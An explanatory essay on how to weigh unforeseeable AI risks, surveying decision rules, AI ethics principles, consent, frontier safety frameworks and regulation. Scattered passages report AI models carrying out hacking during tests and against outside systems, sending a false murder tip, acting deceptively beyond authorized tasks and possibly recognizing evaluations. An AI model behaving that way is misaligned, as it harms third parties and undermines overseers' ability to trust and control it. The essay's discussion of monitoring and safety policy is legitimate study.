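A disaster that is bad enough can dominate a decision however unlikely it is. In a 2009 story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will do it. The offer is therefore worth 1,000 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more skeptical, the mugger could have promised more. Critics see the same trick in arguments about AI, since the loss of humanity's whole future is so large that almost any probability could justify almost any precaution.

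In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price accepts that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. But he argues that this isn't Pascal's mugging in the case of AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. He is right about the published estimates, such as the 5% median in the survey of AI researchers. His reply won't persuade people who think those estimates are worthless, though they have no basis for calling the risk tiny either.

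Price suggests that the risk of extinction from AI should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly one in 10 million. This standard would be extremely hard to meet. In Ord and colleagues' example, the possibility of a mistake left a risk of one in a million, ten times Price's limit, even though the safety report's estimate was one in a billion. But Price is mainly concerned with when people may dismiss a danger. It takes much less evidence to justify studying a danger than banning the technology.

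Ord and colleagues consider whether their argument would prohibit everything. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but so might *not* dropping it, and since nobody knows of a mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. A critic could apply this to unlisted dangers from AI. Building it might cause a disaster nobody has imagined, and not building it might leave people defenseless against a different one. Defenders of caution therefore need a reason to think that building AI adds more danger than it removes. They can argue that a powerful system that acts in unexpected ways is unusually likely to cause new disasters. This is plausible, but it requires evidence about AI, and the mere possibility of catastrophe is not enough.

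### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation that may kill a heart patient, who will die of his disease without it. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever x is below 97%.

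The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would increase life expectancy only if the risk were below one in three. The calculation also assumes that a launch that doesn't kill everyone will lead to rejuvenation, but people who can't list the dangers of superintelligence can't be sure of its benefits either. If the chance of rejuvenation were only 1%, and lifespans otherwise stayed the same, the limit on the risk would be about 25%.

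Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research is reducing the risk. In a simplified version of his model, people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die during each year of waiting. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 2.5% of its current level. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 90%, then to 95% and 97.5%, and each of these gains justifies the wait. The next gain, to 98.75%, is too small, so the best delay is three years. But if research reduced the risk only from 20% to 19% in the first year, it would be better to launch at once.

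In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. For many settings, he recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has angered some people who fear AI. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's online discussion, a critic complained that the calculation assumed away almost all moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse its moral standpoint all things considered, but thought its implications were worth working out. That standpoint counts only people alive now. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that reducing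 the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, because a patient decides for himself, while a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. The people in charge might therefore want to launch sooner than everyone else would.

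The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk people should accept to become richer. In one example from 2024, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If people value every doubling of their income equally, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster than that as people get richer, they should stop after four or five years, when the chance of extinction has reached about 4%. As Bostrom notes, the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

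### Whether to hold a model back for a year

Suppose a company has trained a model much more capable than any before it. The company's tests have found nothing alarming, but it knows that tests miss things, and it could study the model for another year before releasing it. The rules give quite different advice:

| Rule | Advice | What the advice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Release the model if the listed benefits outweigh the listed harms | The list leaves out nothing large |
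| Flawed-argument formula | Don't rely on a very low risk estimate without a second, independent argument | People can roughly estimate how often such arguments fail, and what happens if they do |
| Weak precaution | Adopt affordable safeguards now | The threat is serious enough to count |
| Strong precaution | Hold the model back until the company proves it safe | Waiting has no serious dangers of its own |
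| Gardiner's version | Hold the model back if the odds are unknown and a catastrophe is realistic | People lose little by waiting |
| Dark speculation | Write and price more scenarios before deciding | Underwriters can price events that have never happened |
| Bostrom's timing model | Wait only while safety improves fast enough to make up for the deaths | Only people alive now count, and AI would greatly extend their lives |

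Most of these rules would support isolating the model during tests and monitoring what it does, since the burden of both is small compared with the harm from a serious accident. The year's delay is more controversial. Its value depends mainly on how much safer the model would become and how much people would lose by waiting. Researchers can gather evidence on both questions even while the list of dangers is incomplete.

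## What ethical principles have been proposed for responsible development?

Governments, companies and campaigners have published hundreds of statements of AI principles, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviews 200 of them. Most apply to any AI system and deal with harms people have already seen, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A few concern highly capable AI, and some of those would restrict its development even if nobody could say what might go wrong.

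### Principles for any AI system

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, took the 47 principles in six prominent documents and grouped them under five headings. Four were already standard in medical ethics, and they added explicability:

- Beneficence: AI should benefit people and the planet.
- Non-maleficence: AI should not cause harm, for example by invading people's privacy.
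- Autonomy: people should choose which decisions to hand over to machines, and be able to take them back.
- Justice: people should share the benefits fairly, and AI should not discriminate.
- Explicability: people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

In one proposed framework of five principles, the other four depend on explicability, because nobody can tell whether a system is doing good or harm without understanding what it does. Frontier models fall well short of this standard, since even their developers understand little of how the models work internally.

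Autonomy may be the most useful of the five principles against dangers that nobody has foreseen. Floridi and Cowls want any power given to a machine to be "intrinsically reversible", as when a pilot turns off the autopilot and flies the plane herself. She can do this without having predicted the fault, as long as she notices it in time and still knows how to fly.

In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) counted how many of 84 documents mentioned each principle. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence appeared in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, and solidarity in only six. No principle appeared in all 84, and a later review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) also found none common to all.

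Writers who mention the same principle may disagree about what it requires. On transparency, some wanted companies to disclose source code, while others wanted explanations in non-technical language. Those who mentioned harm mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or physical injury. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country produced any, although the principles concern a risk to everyone.

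The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions now endorse them. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AI systems should be safe in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". A safety clause that the governments strengthened in 2024 depends less on foresight, because it calls for people to be able to override, repair or take out of service any system that exhibits "undesired behaviour".

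The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, calls for thorough monitoring throughout a system's life. This is important because being able to stop a system is not enough if nobody is watching it. During Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests, people could have stopped the models at any time, but the attacks went ahead because nobody intervened. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the recommendation, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*.

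The UNESCO text is meant to cover both the "known and unknown impacts" of AI. It gives a human the final say when people understand a decision to be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. This rule is sensible for a hospital or an army, but it applies only if someone recognizes that the decision is irreversible. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons, for example, did not know they were endangering the ozone layer.

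### Principles for highly capable AI

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles, including several about AI far beyond what existed then. One of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), called capability caution, is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities, because experts don't agree on them. This principle has held up well, since AI solved some famous mathematical problems long before most researchers expected.

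Another Asilomar principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. A third is that people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their "expected impact". This is harder to reconcile with capability caution, because nobody can calculate the expected impact of a danger that hasn't been described.

The principles also call for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could quickly make them much more capable or numerous. AI now does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, but a company could argue that this principle doesn't cover its model because the model was designed to write code and staff decide what to do with the results. Under the last principle, superintelligence should be developed only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit all humanity,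 not one state or organization.

OpenAI's charter, published the following year, made a more specific promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model of an AI race, teams take more precautions when they put some value on a rival's safe success, and a believable promise of this kind could have that effect. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and work out the details case by case.

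The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles*, a newer statement by the company's chief executive, does not repeat the promise (Altman, 2026). Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He accepts much of the unforeseeable-risks argument, writing that AI's emergent behaviors will become "increasingly difficult to predict". He proposes starting cautiously, relaxing the limits as evidence comes in, and releasing systems in stages so that society can adapt to each one.

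Altman traces the practice of releasing AI systems in stages to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about publishing. He now considers that worry misplaced. Staged release works well when early problems are small and visible. It offers much less protection against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and none against accidents that happen before release, such as the break-ins during testing.

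On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much stricter proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is a scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controlled, and strong public support for building it. More than 70,000 people have signed. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

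The consensus condition shifts the burden of proof from critics, who normally have to show that a technology is dangerous, to developers, who would have to convince most scientists that it was safe. One objection is that nobody can study a superintelligence without building one. Supporters can answer that researchers could study weaker systems and prove some properties in advance, although neither would reveal a danger that appears only in more capable systems. Because experts disagree as widely as Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy do, the ban could last for decades, which some signatories would welcome and others might not.

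The ban would not cover human-level AI. Since AI improves unevenly, a company might not know it was about to build superintelligence. The statement also leaves open who would judge whether there was a consensus, and whose public would have to agree.

### Responsible innovation

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten developed a framework for responsible innovation that is a procedure rather than a list of forbidden harms. They published it in 2013, for British research funders who were worried about technologies with uncertain effects. It has four parts:

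- Anticipation: researchers ask early what their work could lead to, including results they don't intend.
- Reflexivity: they examine their own motives and assumptions.
- Inclusion: they involve people outside the project, especially those it may affect.
- Responsiveness: they change course when they learn something new.

*Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen, 2014) presents responsible innovation as a way to proceed "under conditions of ignorance and uncertainty". Its best-known trial was a British climate experiment called SPICE. In 2011 the researchers planned to fly a balloon a kilometer up and spray a little water through a hose. Nobody thought the water was dangerous, but the equipment was a step toward putting reflective particles in the stratosphere to cool the planet. The funders had an independent panel review the plan before allowing the test. The panel was satisfied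 that the test was safe and legal but wanted more work on its wider consequences and on public opinion, so the funders postponed it. In 2012 the researchers canceled the test, partly because people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar technology.

Responsiveness matters most when people can't foresee the harm. Anticipation helps researchers identify more dangers, and reflexivity and inclusion help them find ones they overlooked. But if a company has thought of only 90 of the 100 ways its system could fail, the damage from the other ten depends on how quickly someone notices the failure and whether the company is then willing and able to stop. The company may do more good by learning to shut its system down in an hour instead of a week than by spending its whole safety budget on finding a 91st danger.

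Responsiveness has limits too. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a dilemma: a technology is easy to change while it is new, but its effects only become known once it is hard to change. Reviewing a project in stages helps because each review comes before the next commitment. It also helped that the SPICE researchers depended on a public funder who could make them wait, whereas a private AI company with its own money and several rivals has no such funder.

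### Which principles work against unlisted harms

Some of these principles closely match steps in the unforeseeable-risks argument. Capability caution supports its first premise, that nobody can list what a human-level system will do. UNESCO's rule about irreversible decisions responds to the premise about severity. The Asilomar principle on cooperation and OpenAI's promise to help a rival both address carelessness, since competition gives developers a reason to skip checks. The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence are a strict version of the argument's conclusion.

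The principles also differ in how much people must know before they can apply them:

| What the principle requires | What people have to know or notice |
|---|---|
| Avoid discrimination and protect privacy | What the harm looks like |
| Make systems safe in foreseeable use and misuse | How people will use the system |
| Leave irreversible decisions to a human | That the decision is irreversible |
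| Monitor systems throughout their lives | That something odd has happened |
| Keep the ability to override or withdraw a system | That something is wrong, while there is still time |
| Release systems in stages | That an early stage has gone wrong, before the harm is large |
| Make developers show that a system is safe first | What evidence would be good enough |

Monitoring, reversibility and staged release can all help limit a harm that nobody predicted, but only if people have time to respond. If the first serious failure might be permanent, the only principle that applies early enough is placing the burden of proof on developers to show in advance that a system is safe. It is also the most restrictive of these principles, because it would hold back safe systems as well as dangerous ones.

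### May a few developers take this risk for everyone?

A company could follow most of these principles and still expose eight billion people to a danger they never agreed to. Floridi and Cowls observe that a "small fraction of humanity" is developing technologies that change the lives of almost everyone else. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that will probably help. On this view, a company also needs permission from the people it puts at risk, even if it means well or thinks the risk is low.

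Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal argue in the Ash Center's *AGI and Democracy* (2024) that AGI is a choice, not an inevitability, and that a very small number of people are now making it. They want "a democratic greenlight, not just guardrails", meaning a public decision about whether companies may build AGI as well as rules about how they may build it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* likewise accuses companies of proceeding without "broad public consent", and Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out that some of the same companies talk a great deal about democracy.

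*The perpetual technological cage*, an online essay, argues that superintelligence would be unfair because all of humanity would share the risks while the benefits went mainly to the United States or China. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that the average person might reasonably see the release of AGI as hostile even if the system were aligned and did exactly what its owners wanted.

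The usual reply is that every large technology imposes risks on people who didn't agree to them, as cars do on pedestrians. A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* defends a society in which people are "free to build and sell technologies" within the law, and compares AGI to industrialization, which also changed the lives of people who had no say in it. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who believe in strict moral duties would find it hard to oppose AGI "without hypocrisy", because building it, like driving to work, only raises the possibility that others will die.

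This reply succeeds against the demand that every single person consent. Under that rule, one objector could stop an airport or a vaccine factory. Delay also imposes risks without consent, since a patient who might have lived with the help of advanced AI never agreed to wait for it. (Many people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to save him, but few think the second counts for nothing.)

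The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Cars come fairly close to meeting this standard. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, drivers need licenses and insurance, and governments can lower the speed limit if too many people die. With superintelligence, nobody knows the size of the risk, nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, and people might not be able to change the rules afterward, so companies developing it need a much stronger justification than carmakers do.

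More than a billion people use AI, but using a chatbot to write a letter is not consent to the creation of superintelligence, just as buying a plane ticket is not consent to let the airline test experimental engines over one's house. Some people also use AI because their employers expect it or because they would fall behind colleagues who do, and billions don't use it at all.

Consent is especially difficult when nobody can list the dangers, because people normally have to know what they are agreeing to. US rules partly address this problem in medical research by requiring researchers, when appropriate, to tell volunteers that an experimental treatment may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable". A volunteer can accept this because she knows that some risks are unknown, doctors will watch her closely, and she can leave the trial whenever she wants. Humanity could also accept AI knowing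 that some risks are unknown, and could monitor it closely, but might not be able to withdraw.

The most defensible form of the argument is that people should decide collectively before taking steps they may be unable to reverse, and leave the rest to ordinary regulation. Altman agrees at least in principle, writing that key decisions about AI should not be "just made by AI labs". Polling by the organizers of the Statement on Superintelligence suggests that the public would not simply approve such steps. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. However, the organizers are campaigners, and answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. Voters in one country also could not consent on behalf of people in others.

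### Are the principles too vague to be useful?

Several scholars think principles like these accomplish little. In a 2022 article, *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Luke Munn described them as meaningless, isolated and toothless because people dispute what they mean, the industry mostly ignores them, and breaking them has no consequences.

The charge of vagueness is easy to support. One Asilomar principle is that highly advanced AI should respect the social processes on which "the health of society depends". *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* objects that people disagree about what a healthy society is, so the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principle reasonably. Defenders can reply that 193 countries would never have agreed on a detailed text. They can also point out that laws use vague terms such as "reasonable care",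 but courts clarify those terms by applying them to one case after another, and no court decides cases under the Asilomar principles.

Vagueness can even help a principle cover dangers that nobody has listed. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions did not include using the form through which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip. A broad rule against deceiving people would have covered this, though the model would still have had to apply it sensibly.

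Principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more varied collections of personal data to make a system less biased, while privacy requires giving people more control over their data. A company deciding whether to hold back a powerful model for a year faces a similar conflict, because releasing it could help people (beneficence) but waiting could prevent harm (non-maleficence). The UNESCO text acknowledges such tensions and calls for weighing them case by case. Doctors and judges also handle conflicting principles this way, but it means a company can usually find a principle to support what it already wanted to do. Floridi and Cowls warn of a "market for principles" in which organizations shop for the most appealing set.

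Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that the comparison with medicine fails in other ways. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a long professional tradition, tested methods for putting principles into practice, and licenses they can lose. AI developers have very little of this and must also satisfy investors. Mittelstadt's suggestions included licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but he did not conclude that people should abandon principles.

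A 2018 experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues, cited in Thilo Hagendorff's review of 22 sets of AI guidelines, is the most direct evidence that principles don't change behavior. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from their field. Reading a professional code of ethics beforehand made no significant difference to their decisions. This is a good reason not to expect much from a document that employees read once, but it doesn't show that principles are useless to a regulator or a safety team with the power to delay a release.

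A company can also rewrite its own principles. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Fortune (2026) reviews how the wording changed and quotes the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who complains that the missions of OpenAI's foundation and its business no longer explicitly mention safety. He thinks this will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety.

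Principles that are not legally binding have sometimes led to binding rules. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on human beings, and within a few years American regulators had rewritten their rules to reflect it. A similar process has begun with AI. Floridi and Cowls trace their five principles from a European forum to the European Commission's expert group and then to the OECD, though Floridi chaired the forum and sat on the expert group, so he was responsible for part of that influence. The European Union's AI Act now defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD.

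## Do the principles bind anyone in practice?

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the Asilomar principles. But since 2023, the leading AI developers have made promises about their own models based on some of those principles, and a few governments have begun to write the promises into law.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for dealing with dangerous abilities in its models. The developer names an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and chooses tests to detect it. It also sets a threshold, the level at which the ability becomes seriously dangerous, and promises protective measures for any model that reaches it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

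Anthropic published the first one in 2023. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and covers four abilities:

| Dangerous ability | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it thinks every developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filter requests, control access and pay people to find flaws | The model doesn't make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
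| Replacing the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | Even well-funded groups can't reliably get around the protections |
| Sabotaging important work that people have entrusted to it | Report on its models' abilities and behavior, and on how it monitors them | The model won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
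| Automating AI research or greatly speeding it up | Log all critical development work, improve security and get an outside review | Users, employees and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report describing the remaining dangers and explaining whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether the report is good enough. The board and a separate trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

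The policy makes only two promises to delay, both for models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, where Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model predicts the most danger. In other cases, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

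### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so at double speed the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

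In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that such decisions were becoming "more subjective than we would like". It revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down by the same amount.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. It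 based this decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, according to the filing as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

Meeting the threshold did not force Anthropic to stop, because its rivals were close behind. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. METR had already reviewed the company's research, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The details that would let outsiders check how fast AI is improving could also help rivals improve their own AI.

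Anthropic has also voluntarily slowed its own work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

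The company gave something up by taking these steps, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company could stop all work for six weeks out of twelve and still make as much progress as it did in twelve weeks a year earlier.

### How the promises have changed

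Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The rewrite also introduced the Risk Reports and a set of public safety goals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

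Anthropic had made a smaller change earlier, at a convenient time. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the standard had to protect against. It reasoned that criminals were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and now handles it through its terms of service. Fortune (2025) reports that the company would consider releasing a "high risk" model with adequate protections, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The previous limit was "medium", but OpenAI applied it to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change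 for high-risk models is smaller than it sounds. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the new version is better than the old one, partly because it covers misaligned models used inside the company, but is too vague to be much of a commitment.

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. In September it added harmful manipulation, a kind of danger OpenAI had just stopped tracking. It also gave more attention to models that might resist correction or shutdown. But in February it had written that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

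All three companies have therefore made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. Such promises can slow a race if each company can check that the others are keeping theirs, but otherwise each has an excuse to go ahead.

### Dangers without a threshold

Fry's examples of risk-based regulation include European meat inspection. Inspectors look for bacteria such as *Salmonella*, and they already know that the bacteria exist and what illness they cause. A frontier safety framework requires similar knowledge. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has named and can measure. A model with some other dangerous ability could pass every test, and the company would have no threshold at which it had to stop.

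OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. A company should look for such risks, but it can't set a threshold for one it hasn't yet identified.

Some protective measures can catch risks beyond those covered by the thresholds that trigger them. Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It made this plan because of automated research, but the search could also find a problem nobody had thought to list.

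### Safety cases

A developer can instead write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. With a threshold, a company may go ahead unless its tests find a danger, but with a safety case it must first convince whoever reviews the argument. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

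Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. One of the eight claims in its section on misalignment is that severe, widespread, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained the present models, and tests of their behavior. The company therefore has to give reasons for thinking that its tests haven't missed something, which no threshold requires it to do.

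Unlisted dangers mostly come under the seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which roughly means that Anthropic has considered the important ways its models could cause a catastrophe. If this claim is false, the overall conclusion could be false even if every other claim is true. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might recognize tests more often than it thinks.

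A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the fault that destroyed it. An AI developer has a commercial reason to make similar assumptions in its own safety case. Independent reviewers could help, but those who review Anthropic's Risk Reports can publish criticisms but cannot stop the company from going ahead.

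### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how they made a model and publish a summary of its training data. For the most powerful models, they must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. It lists four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies that sign it also agree to look for other dangers.

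On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to The Next Web, it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed a milder California law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. They may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

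A company subject to SB 53 must keep its promises but largely decides what to promise. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. In May it published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk levels for the four dangers named in the European code. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The promises regulators can enforce may therefore be narrower than the ones people have read about.

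Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and could be fined up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

The US government has relied on the companies instead. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for four layers of checks, including evaluators from outside the company and independent board-level oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means nobody can take a company to court for breaking it.

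In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, publish a voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0. The first version, from July 2025, set "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings, so it depends on named dangers, much like the American frameworks. China's binding rules mainly cover AI services offered to the public and what those services may produce.

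*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report by Chinese and international experts, compared how well 24 countries had prepared. Most had set up suitable institutions, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This gap is serious when dangers are unforeseen, because one country's accident may be the first warning other countries get. The United States and China have taken a small step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes the agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

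International scientific bodies can help governments agree on the evidence, but they can't compel anyone to act on it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out shared priorities for safety research. A United Nations scientific panel on AI issued a preliminary report in July 2026, and the General Assembly has asked the panel to inform policy without prescribing it.

### A shelved model, an investigation and a lawsuit

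On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release because of its own tests, but those tests were for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI already knew about.

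The next day, as Basu recounts, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Voluntary restraint depends on whether the people who receive such warnings heed them, and outsiders usually find out only afterward. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

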